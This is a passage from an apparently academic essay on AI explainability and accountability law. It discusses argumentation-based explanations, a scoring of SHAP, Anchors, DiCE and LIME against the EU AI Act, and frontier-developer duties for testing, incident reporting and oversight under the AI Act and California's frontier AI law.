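Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour systems that represent a decision as competing arguments, any of which a person can challenge. One version turns a precedent into a rule for each side and a third rule that settles which of the two takes priority. For the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital, one rule would be that missed payments count against a borrower, and another that illness excuses them. The applicant could then see that the dispute was about which rule takes priority, and argue that point. This approach suits a system that reasons with such rules. Applied to a neural network, it would be another post hoc explanation, with the same doubts about faithfulness.

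Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten existing explanation methods against the AI Act. They rated each method's explanations from 1 to 5 on properties such as leaving out irrelevant inputs, staying stable under small changes, and being short. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. A lawyer on the team decided which properties each article requires. The overall score for Article 86 is the average of the faithfulness, robustness and brevity scores, each on a scale up to 1.

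Robustness combines stability, which they treat as mandatory and give a weight of 1, with resistance to deliberate manipulation, which they treat as partly required and give a weight of 0.5. Anchors, the rule-finding method, has ratings of 1 and 3 out of 5 on these, or 0.2 and 0.6:

robustness = (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33

The same calculation for four of the methods gives these results. DiCE generates counterfactual explanations.

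| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, and changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings on the separate properties. That test did not vary the ratings, which are the weaker part. SHAP has the highest rating for faithfulness, although Bilodeau and colleagues found that it predicts the effect of small changes little better than chance.

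The averaging is also questionable. Anchors ranks second because its rules are so short, despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory. A court would be unlikely to accept that brevity makes up for an explanation that changes each time the lender runs the software. The counterfactual method scores below SHAP, although counterfactual information is the only kind that the Court of Justice suggested might be sufficient under the GDPR. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance. The scores are more useful to an engineer choosing which methods to try than to a lender defending its choice to a regulator.

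### What governments ask of frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier developers, have different duties. Governments mostly want to know what the developer tested, what risks it found and what went wrong after release. They do not ask developers to explain each of the millions of answers their models give every day.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to document that work. The company must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can request documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to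 restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amending regulation changed the dates for the high-risk rules but not for these duties, and it expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, works in a similar way. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

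These rules fit Bovens's definition of accountability better than most of the rights to explanation do, because they name a forum, give it information and let it impose consequences. They also address a weakness of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, which is that Anthropic tested its own model. An expert appointed by the Commission could repeat such tests with access to the model. But the rules give no role to the person harmed, who gets no account of their own case from an incident report to a regulator.

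AI developers come closest to having to explain their models when they report incidents. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a report should include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. The analysis should cover the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failure of safeguards. Developers can establish much of this from logs and by running the model again. The code does not require them to identify the mechanism inside the network that produced the output, which researchers often could not do.
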